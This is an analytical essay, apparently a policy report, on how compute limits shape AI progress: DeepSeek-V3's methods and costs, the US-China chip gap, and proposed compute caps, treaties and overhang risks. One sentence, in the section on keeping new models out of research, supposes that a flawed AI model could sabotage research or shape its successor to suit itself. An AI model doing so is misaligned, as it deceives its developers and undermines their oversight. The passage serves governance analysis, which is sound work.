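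Multi-head latent attention saves memory when the model writes text. V3 has 128 attention heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers apiece, so an ordinary Transformer of this shape would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 compresses these to 512 numbers, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values, and adds 64 that encode the token's position. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, that comes to 576 × 2 × 61 = 70,272 bytes per token. A text of 100,000 tokens takes up about 7 gigabytes, compared with 52 for Llama 3.1 405B.

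Finally, V3 learned to predict the next two tokens instead of only one. Its prediction of the second token is right 80% to 90% of the time, which lets it generate text about 1.8 times as fast.

Few of the ideas behind V3 were new. Researchers had trained networks with low-precision numbers by 2017, although no open model of this size had used 8-bit training before V3. That method had to wait for hardware, because the H100 and H800 belong to the first generation of Nvidia's data-centre chips that can calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers. DualPipe builds on schedules published between 2018 and 2023, and training the model to predict an extra token builds on a 2024 paper. DeepSeek invented latent attention and first used it in its previous model, but it solves the same problem as multi-query attention, which dates from 2019. DeepSeek's main achievement was making all of these methods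 work together on a large scale, even though the export rules had slowed the links between its chips.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek put the cost of V3 at $5.576 million, which became the best-known number about the model. The figure is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek states that it covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. For example, DeepSeek tested its 8-bit method on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens. V3 also learned from the output of an R1-type reasoning model, which DeepSeek had to train separately. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips.

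The experiments probably used more compute than the final run. Cunningham (2026) suggests in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that a final run may account for a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. At that ratio, developing V3 would have taken at least 14 million chip-hours, or more than nine months on 2,048 chips. The comparison with Llama is still reasonable because Meta's figure also leaves out experiments.

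A company with 2,048 good chips can complete one impressive training run, but it can try far fewer ideas beforehand than a company with 100,000. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek gave a more concrete account a year later. They had designed a network that could connect up to 16,384 chips, about the number Meta used for Llama 3.1, but installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". With the full network, a training run of the same length could have used eight times as much compute.

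Money may matter more for other companies. Brookings, an American think tank, blames Chinese start-ups' shortage of compute on limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba, one of the richest Chinese developers, plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Lifting the controls would therefore not give China as much compute as the US has.

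### The gap in months and in chips

In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, though the US would keep a large advantage in total compute. A year later, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found the capability gap roughly steady on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but quoted Tang Jie of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.AI) as saying that it might be widening. In November 2026, Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026) that the US led by six to nine months.

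Wang also estimated that the US has about seven times as much compute as China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has nine times as much, but that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia was running about 105,000 of the company's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. One 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the site is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

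Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 already has.

China cannot quickly make up the difference with its own chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. The main bottleneck is fast memory, which the US restricted in 2024. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte to grow over those years.

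### Training on Chinese chips

Even so, Chinese companies have begun to train large models on Chinese hardware. Meituan, best known for food delivery, said in June 2026 that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. LongCat has 1.6 trillion weights but uses about 48 billion of them for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, training it on 35 trillion tokens of text took about 10^25 FLOP, roughly three times as much as training DeepSeek-V3.

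Cunningham finds the claim technically plausible and estimates that the run took about 33 days. The resulting model was competent but well below the best, roughly on par with Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

Chinese chips appear to lag further behind Nvidia's in training models than in running them. According to a leaked transcript, Liang told investors in 2026 that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham calls that ratio reasonable for running models, where memory speed often matters most. For training, he estimates that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips, because training needs more raw arithmetic and constant communication between chips. SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of one DeepSeek model.

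Chinese chips therefore weaken the controls over time, but getting around them is still expensive. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, still reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs.

### Why the lag is so short

We can roughly estimate the lag that the compute gap alone should cause. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year. By one of the estimates discussed earlier, better algorithms triple that rate, so the leaders' effective compute grows about 12 times a year. A developer who knew all the leaders' methods but had a ninth of their compute would be ten or eleven months behind. With Parrack's ratio of 3.5 for individual laboratories, the lag would be about six months.

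The observed lag of six to nine months is therefore close to what we would expect if Chinese developers had less compute but almost the same knowledge. All the inputs are uncertain, and gains from Chinese ingenuity could offset a delay in learning American secrets. But the short lag is not in itself evidence that the controls failed, or that scarcity made Chinese researchers unusually inventive.

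Scarcity clearly changed what the Chinese labs worked on. DeepSeek designed its routing around the H800's slow links, and Meituan divided its training work in six ways to make up for weak chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese focus on other kinds of progress partly to such constraints and partly to government policy. Some of this work only recovers performance lost to the chip controls. For example, limiting each token to four servers is much less useful to a company with faster links.

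Methods that save compute for everyone, such as latent attention, do not close the gap either, because once they are public, American companies can copy them and apply them to more chips. Epoch AI doubts that companies with less compute innovate faster. It points out that testing new algorithms takes a lot of compute, and that Google and OpenAI, which both have plenty, developed the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models.

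Copying from American companies probably explains more. Parrack estimates that an American laboratory with 3.5 times as much compute can do research about 1.9 times as fast. Its lead should keep growing if none of its results reach rivals. A roughly constant lead suggests that many results do reach them, through published papers, researchers who change jobs, and models that show what is possible. Several companies built their own reasoning models within months of o1's release. But a company that learns a new method the day it is released still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it.

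Chinese developers have also trained models on the output of American ones. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI notes that distilling R1 into a smaller model takes only about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. It estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar abilities severalfold, though probably less than tenfold. As with DistilBERT, someone must first train the larger model.

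The evidence suggests that the controls slowed Chinese developers, and that access to American knowledge and models kept the delay to months. The size of the effect is much harder to establish, because Chinese models might have lagged by several months even without the controls, given the difference in investment, and nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done if they could have bought all the chips they wanted.

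### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies also had more compute than the US rules suggest, because they could use foreign computing power remotely. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts this remote access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, about 12 times the capacity of Horinger. Shortly before the US introduced its rule on remote access, the report forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

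These numbers are very uncertain. Cloud companies do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know either unless it requires the companies to check who their customers are. An estimate such as nine to one can also change a lot depending on whether rented chips count as American or Chinese.

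Smuggling and stockpiles add to the uncertainty. H800s like DeepSeek's were legal when Nvidia first sold them, and a ban on new sales does not remove chips that a company already has. In July 2026 a senior White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with banned GB300 chips and using GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

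If Chinese companies had far more compute than the official rules allowed, their progress is weaker evidence that developers can do well with limited compute. A well-enforced limit might then slow them more than the controls of the past four years did.

### Looking for a jump when supply loosened

If the controls had left Chinese laboratories with a backlog of ideas waiting for computing power, their models should have improved unusually fast after the US relaxed the controls. No such jump is visible so far. In April 2026, nine months after the US agreed to allow H20 sales again and four months after it decided to allow H200 sales, Epoch AI still found the capability gap between US and Chinese models roughly steady.

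This is weak evidence of what a real end to the controls would do. The H20 does the arithmetic used in training at only about 15% of the H100's speed, so it is more useful for running models than for building them. The H200, which does this arithmetic as fast as an H100, would have been a better test. The Council on Foreign Relations considered what would happen if the US exported three million H200s in 2026. That would have equalled about 37 Horingers, and more than China could produce for itself until at least 2028. But this was only a scenario, and Parrack's ratio of nine to one, from October 2026, suggests that exports on that scale had not happened.

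The closest thing to a jump is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which impressed American observers when it came out in July 2026. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot had gained access to much better chips before then. But he also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, so we can't tell how much the chips contributed. Training K3 also did not take an enormous amount of compute. Cunningham estimates its main training run at about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming that Moonshot used as much text as Meituan. By his figures, 50,000 GB300s could theoretically complete that run in around five days, and the same number of Huawei's newer chips could do it in about seven weeks.

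### Slower releases after November 2026

The rule on remote access may provide a better test, in the opposite direction. A week after it took effect, The Business Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November, but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that flagship models at DeepSeek are stalling too.

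These expectations come from unnamed sources, and the rule is too new to have caused all of the delay. One source blamed part of the delay at Z.AI on American companies' better defences against distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened those defences at about the same time as the government restricted remote access, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

If Moonshot's estimate is right, losing rented chips would halve its pace but not stop it. Research on efficient designs is also continuing. In late November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, according to the company, a new design that lets it match models three or four times as large. Such a design lets Z.AI do more with its limited compute now. If the benefit holds at larger sizes, the company would also gain more from extra chips if the US relaxed the rules again.

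## Proposed caps on compute, and which ideas they would have stopped

Export controls limit the chips that one country can buy. Several newer proposals would limit what every developer, including American companies, may do with its chips. Nobody has tried such a cap, but researchers have published the experiments behind most of today's methods, so we can check which methods a cap would have ruled out. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 methods and found that even a very strict cap would have allowed about half of them, though none of the most recent ones.

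### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett started with two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, because their developers describe the training in detail. He listed the methods used to pretrain these models and their predecessors, from the Transformer to ways of dividing work among chips. For each method, he read the original paper, estimated the compute used to train every model in it, and added up the estimates. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. The models in the Transformer paper took an estimated total of 4 × 10^19 FLOP to train, on one machine with eight graphics cards.

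Nine of the 36 took almost no FLOP. Most of these do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so their inventors did not need to train a model to check its quality. Some still needed a lot of hardware. One was a scheme for dividing a model among chips, which its inventors tested on the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

For the other 27, compute per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% interval: 1.9 to 3.4). Compute per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so spending per innovation nearly doubled each year.

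Barnett then considered two kinds of cap, one on the total number of operations and one on the speed of the hardware that anyone may own. A cap on operations set at the level of GPT-2's training, about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, would have allowed 21 of the 36 innovations, one of them only just. A hardware cap of eight H100s would have allowed 13 or 14 of the 23 innovations for which Barnett found hardware figures. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

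Sorting his list by date makes the cap look more effective:

| Year of publication | Innovations | Within GPT-2's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | 15 | 13 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 8 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

Part of the trend comes from the choice of models, because five of the eight innovations from 2024 are DeepSeek's own, and DeepSeek could test its methods on larger models than most academic groups can. But if the growth continues, Barnett expects the median innovation of 2028 to need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. It would also need about 10^24 FLOP, unless it is one of the innovations that need almost none. Caps at those levels might then slow algorithmic progress, although developers used 10 to 100 times those amounts to train frontier models in 2025.

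The hardware result also omits most of the compute-heavy methods, since 12 of the 15 innovations that exceed GPT-2's compute have no hardware figure. A cap on operations mostly affects new designs, while a cap on hardware mostly affects ways of using many chips at once. Applying both caps to Barnett's list leaves only 12 to 14 of the 36 innovations.

Barnett notes that published papers leave out failed experiments, and that confirming a method on larger models often takes much more compute than the original paper used. Leaving out this compute makes a cap look weaker than it would be. But researchers under a cap would adapt by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones sooner and looking for ideas that suit small models. The totals are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but may exceed what they needed. The list also excludes private methods at companies such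 as OpenAI, and everything developers do after pretraining, including reinforcement learning for reasoning.

Finally, Barnett counts every innovation equally. The Transformer is one entry out of 36, but the MIT group credits it with most of the algorithmic gain from 2012 to 2023. Its inventors needed only 2% of the compute that the GPT-2 cap allows, so the cap would not have stopped them. But developers would have gained much less from the Transformer under the cap, because its advantage grows with scale.

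### Finding, confirming and using an idea

A cap can prevent researchers from finding an idea. DeepMind's experiments for the Chinchilla rule, which relates network size to the amount of training text, took about 10^23 FLOP, or 55 times GPT-2's training compute. Researchers limited to small networks would have had little reason to look for a new rule, because using the earlier one did little harm at that size.

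A cap can also prevent developers from confirming that a published idea works at scale, leaving them to guess. OpenAI researchers introduced fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to supply a missing passage from the text on either side, in experiments that used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. By Barnett's figures, DeepSeek then used 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP to check the method for its own programming model.

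Small experiments can mislead about what will work in larger models. In the Chicago experiments, the combined gain from normalisation and rotary position codes fell by about half when the model doubled in size. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning failed on two small models but succeeded on larger ones. Whether gains carry over from small models to large ones is a central question for forecasts of very rapid progress, according to a guest essay published by Epoch AI. If the important gains do not, AI systems that do research will need a lot of compute to make use of their ideas.

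Lastly, a cap can prevent people from using a well-known idea. Williams published his rule for reinforcement learning in 1992, and no cap on compute would have stopped him. But DeepSeek applied a version of that rule to a base model that had taken about 1,700 times as much compute to train as GPT-2.

If a cap prevents researchers from finding an idea, the idea does not join the stock of known algorithms. If it only prevents them from confirming that the idea works, the idea joins the stock as one of many candidates of unknown value. If it only prevents use, people can use the idea as soon as they have the compute. Barnett's list suggests that a cap on training would restrict use far more than discovery, so the stock would probably keep growing.

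### How much a shortage of compute slows discovery

Barnett's method shows whether researchers would have had enough compute to develop an idea, but not how long they would have taken to find it. A laboratory with enough compute for any one experiment may still progress slowly if it can run only a few. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a compute slowdown would affect the pace of progress.

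They measure progress by METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task, in terms of how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially. Whitfill and colleagues link the two with a pair of equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A × C is the effective compute. The second equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve. This speed rises with E, the compute spent on experiments. A positive β means each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

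By their estimates, ten times as much effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. With λ/β at about 0.95, ten times as much compute for experiments eventually makes algorithms about nine times as efficient. A company that raises both kinds of compute tenfold therefore gets about 89 times the effective compute and a time horizon 7.7 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, slightly less than half of the increase comes from better algorithms.

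In this model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The same equations imply that algorithms would keep improving under a fixed ceiling on compute, but more and more slowly.

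The evidence for the model is limited. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where models of different sizes share the same algorithms, time horizon rises with training compute roughly as the model predicts. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive, since it covers only two families and the gains seem to level off slightly at the top of the range, which would make the delays longer.

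The largest uncertainty is whether algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments rather than on the number or quality of researchers. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, and halving compute growth still reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45%. But the model rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on the same chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls a shortage of compute the best objection to such a loop, but argues that it will probably matter only in the late stages. If so, a cap imposed after AI systems had taken over most research would delay progress much less than Whitfill and colleagues estimate.

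### A treaty that also restricts research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit where Barnett works, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of MIRI's draft treaty, which Barnett co-wrote.

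| Training run | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is about a quarter of the compute that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1. People could keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A training run on 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper limit.

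These limits on training would not have prevented researchers from finding any of the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue. All of them took less than 10^24 FLOP, and 24 took less than 10^22. Those totals cover every run in a paper, while the treaty's thresholds apply to single runs.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well. If algorithms keep getting three times more efficient each year, then five years from now a training run of 10^24 FLOP will match one of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. The authorities would have to keep lowering the thresholds, and eventually ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to matter. A single discovery could also bring several years of progress at once, with little warning. And a method outside deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

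The treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on ways to train models outside monitored facilities. It would allow research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate models. An international body would decide which restricted research may continue under monitoring and which is prohibited. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

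To enforce this, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. They would also check that training runs between the two thresholds use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

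### Plan A and the 15% cap

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its *AI 2027* scenario, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what the group thinks governments should do. The plan depends on the United States and China regulating AI jointly, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In the plan's scenario, American leaders will not slow down alone because they expect China to continue and gain a dangerous advantage.

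MIRI's treaty would keep prohibited research from spreading. Plan A instead calls for "total research transparency", which would let each side see the other's research. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence supports this, arguing that people could learn which lines of research are dangerous and agree to stop them. But by then, all the parties would know about those ideas, so a ban could only limit how far anyone developed or used them.

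The group has also proposed rules that the United States could adopt alone. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) listed four options, starting with a temporary pause. Another would require companies to devote at least 70% of their compute to serving customers and at least 25% to safety research, and to publish the code and results of that research. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including research on more capable models.

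*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes a simpler rule. Companies could use no more than 15% of their compute for capabilities research, which covers experiments on algorithms and data, the training of more capable models, and AI systems that help with either. They would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and outside auditors would check the disclosures. In the proposal's invented example, a company starts out using about 66% of its compute for such research.

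Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", the point at which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, by a year. They do not think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Going from 66% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute grows 4.1 times a year, as the training compute of notable models has, its research compute returns to the old level after about 13 months and then stays about 13 months behind where it would have been without the cap. This calculation leaves out any feedback from AI systems speeding up research, which could lengthen or shorten the delay.

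How much the cap would slow algorithmic progress at first depends on how far labour can replace compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same amount of labour, a 4.4-fold cut in compute would make software progress about 1.9 times slower. But AI systems now do a growing share of the labour, and the cap also covers the compute they run on. If labour fell by the same factor as compute, progress would be 4.4 times slower. Tadepalli favours limits on research compute because researchers need it to find out which of their ideas work.

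The 15% cap would put few individual ideas out of reach. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s, slightly fewer than SpaceX has at Colossus 2, could still use 150,000 of them for capabilities research. Running at 40% of full speed, these chips could perform all the operations behind the most compute-intensive innovation in Barnett's catalogue in about two hours. But the cap would make companies test fewer ideas and train smaller models with the ones that worked.

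The rule also depends on telling capabilities research from everything else. Larsen and Dean admit that capabilities research is hard to define crisply, and would include any work that helps with both safety and capabilities. In the supplements to *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies had a lot to gain from misreporting. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any limit on research inputs would need verified disclosures of compute allocation, even if the limit does not mention compute.

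### Keeping new models out of research

Lifland and colleagues suggest one such limit, under which companies would automate their own research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. The newest models would then have less influence over the design of their successors, and a flawed model would have less opportunity to sabotage the research or shape the next model to suit itself.

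This rule would slow discovery by leaving companies with less capable AI systems to do research, though they could still run any experiment. Its effect depends on how much of the research AI systems do and how much those systems improve in nine months. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean judge a compute cap to be about as good as such a delay or slightly better. They would prefer to combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately, while more of a delay's benefits come later.

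| Proposal | Main limit | Effect on ideas |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | 10^24 FLOP per training run | Bans research towards superintelligence |
| Plan A | Rules agreed by the US and China | Shares research, then bans some of it |
| August 2026 proposal | At most 5% of compute outside customer service and public safety research | Very few capabilities experiments |
| November 2026 proposal | 15% of compute for capabilities research | Fewer experiments, smaller training runs |
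| Nine-month delay | Only older models may automate research | Less capable AI researchers |

### Objections to restricting research

Many scientists object to restricting research because others can check a result only if researchers publish enough to reproduce it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of Plan A, defends open and reproducible AI science on these grounds. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that AI improves through both compute and algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other.

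They also point to mixed precedents. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. But the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its best-known case, against a magazine, in 1979. The United States also restricted exports of encryption technology as a military item until 1996. The most encouraging precedent is a voluntary agreement from 1975, when biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

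Enforcement is probably the stronger objection. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that algorithms are much harder to restrain than chips because research is harder to monitor. He also discusses how better algorithms make any compute outside the system more powerful, which could limit how long an agreement lasts. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large projects, but acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware would be harder to detect. They think legal penalties and social disapproval would still deter most researchers, because most want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

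The evidence on scale-dependent algorithms supports the case for enforcement, at least for language models. If the benefits of most valuable ideas appear only with a lot of compute, researchers working secretly on a few chips would struggle to tell which ideas to pursue. The Transformer is a reason not to rely on this too heavily, since eight graphics cards were enough to find it.

Slower research also delays benefits such as better medicines. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take extra compute for safety work from either its customers or its capabilities research. If the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, taking compute from customers early on reduces it to 51% in the baseline version. The best rule that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one percentage point more, so most of the gain in safety does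 not require slower research. But the model assumes a limit on how long any capability may be delayed, and the results depend on guesses about how much safety research achieves.

Carlsmith replies that the argument about lost benefits ignores the worst case. If there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by slowing AI development, refusing ever to slow down means that in those scenarios "our plan is to die". This is a good argument for being able to restrict AI development, but it doesn't show that any particular restriction would work. Scher and colleagues also accept that their treaty would give up some benefits, though they expect the exemption for specific applications to preserve many of them.

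Some critics fear that an American slowdown would hand the lead to China. Parrack replies that the US advantage in compute matters more than the few months by which its models are ahead. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models and algorithms to copy. China's record since 2022 supports Lifland and colleagues, because the small gap owed much to Chinese access to American research and models.

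Restrictions also concentrate power. Whoever decides which research is dangerous gains control over a major technology, and the monitoring that enforces the restrictions could also help a government suppress dissent. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider the alternative worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give a handful of people unrivalled power. Carlsmith considers concentration of power one of the main ways international restrictions could do more harm than good.

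Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects to pauses more than to restrictions in general. Leicht thinks stopping AI development and then resuming it from a worse position would be a blunder, but is more open to adjusting its speed if somebody works out what this means in practice. Carlsmith also lists overhangs among the dangers, because society might have to absorb the accumulated progress all at once.

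## What happens when a restriction on compute is lifted

Overhangs, which Carlsmith lists among the dangers of restricting AI, are also a common argument against pausing AI at all. Critics of a pause pressed this argument in 2023, and some people who now want an international slowdown share the worry. The full argument has five premises:

1. The hardware that developers could use keeps growing while the restriction lasts.
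2. Researchers keep finding better algorithms.
3. When the restriction ends, developers can quickly turn the extra chips and ideas into more capable AI.
4. The restriction ends suddenly and more or less completely.
5. The burst of progress does more harm than the delay did good.

Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree to hold back AI software while the world kept building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) describes what might happen if the deal collapsed. The world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 as when the deal began, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. By the plan's own estimate, ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Anyone who broke the deal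 could also start using every algorithm that companies had published and regulators had banned.

The figure for 2040 comes from applying the same guess four times, so a small error in the guess compounds. If the factor were three instead of five, the explosion would take four or five days, which is still alarmingly fast.

### Two models of what a cap stores up

How much a cap stores up depends on whether better algorithms help at every scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare two simple models:

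C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the compute used for training, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. In the first model, algorithms are scale-neutral, so doubling A doubles capability at any level of compute. The second model is an extreme case of scale dependence, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² until compute grows.

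Suppose that A and T both start at 1 and that a government holds T at 1 for three years. If ideas improve threefold a year, A reaches 27 in that time. If the available hardware doubles every year despite the cap, T can rise to 8 on the day the cap ends.

| | Just before the end | Just after | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = A × T | 27 × 1 = 27 | 27 × 8 = 216 | 8-fold |
| C = min(A, T) × T | 1 × 1 = 1 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 64-fold |
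| Either model, if no ideas accumulate | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 8 = 8 | 8-fold |

Without a cap, developers would also have spent more each year. If T had grown fourfold a year, it would have reached 64, and capability would have reached 27 × 64 = 1,728 in both models.

A compute cap therefore limits capability more when algorithms are scale-dependent, but lifting it causes a larger jump. With scale-neutral algorithms, capability rises 27-fold under the cap and jumps eightfold when it is lifted. With scale-dependent algorithms, capability does not rise under the cap, then jumps 64-fold when it is lifted.

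Uncapped capability grows 12-fold a year, so the eightfold jump equals about ten months of normal progress and the 64-fold jump about 20 months. Even after these jumps, developers remain ten months behind the old trend in the first model and 16 months behind in the second. Both jumps are also far short of the ten years of progress that would make a large discontinuity. A three-year cap could not cause one merely by letting developers catch up, because they would have only three years of progress to make up.

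In the second model, some catch-up growth would continue after the jump, because developers would still have more ideas than they had the hardware to use. If T went back to growing fourfold a year, capability would grow 16-fold a year for about four years, compared with 12-fold before the cap.

### Whether researchers find ideas they cannot use

The example assumes that researchers under a cap find large-scale ideas as fast as ever. Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Many of the best recent algorithms may suit large training runs because researchers expected to have the compute for them. They suggest that one reason we don't already know exactly how to build superintelligence, with only the chips missing, is that researchers short of compute have no incentive to look for algorithms that need more of it and could not test them anyway. Under a long restriction, researchers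 might look instead for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent.

Ideas of that kind would weaken the cap while it lasted, but they would make the jump in capability smaller when it ended. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms have improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale. At that rate, capability in the example would rise gradually to 3.4 during the cap and then jump to 27. The jump would still be eightfold, but it would come entirely from hardware.

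Some ideas that are useful at large scale would probably be discovered anyway, as Williams's learning rule and the Transformer were. But their inventors could already use them at the scale available to them, and did not need to foresee the later uses. The Chinchilla rule had no such use at small scale.

The outcome also depends heavily on how long people expect the restriction to last. A company that expects a cap to end in three years has a strong reason to prepare for its removal, while one that expects it to be permanent does not. The argument about incentives therefore applies best to the restrictions that are least likely to end.

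Plan A's research transparency could weaken the incentive further. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, notes that rivals could then quickly copy any advance. The author still expects many researchers to keep working on capabilities because they want to do that work whether or not it pays.

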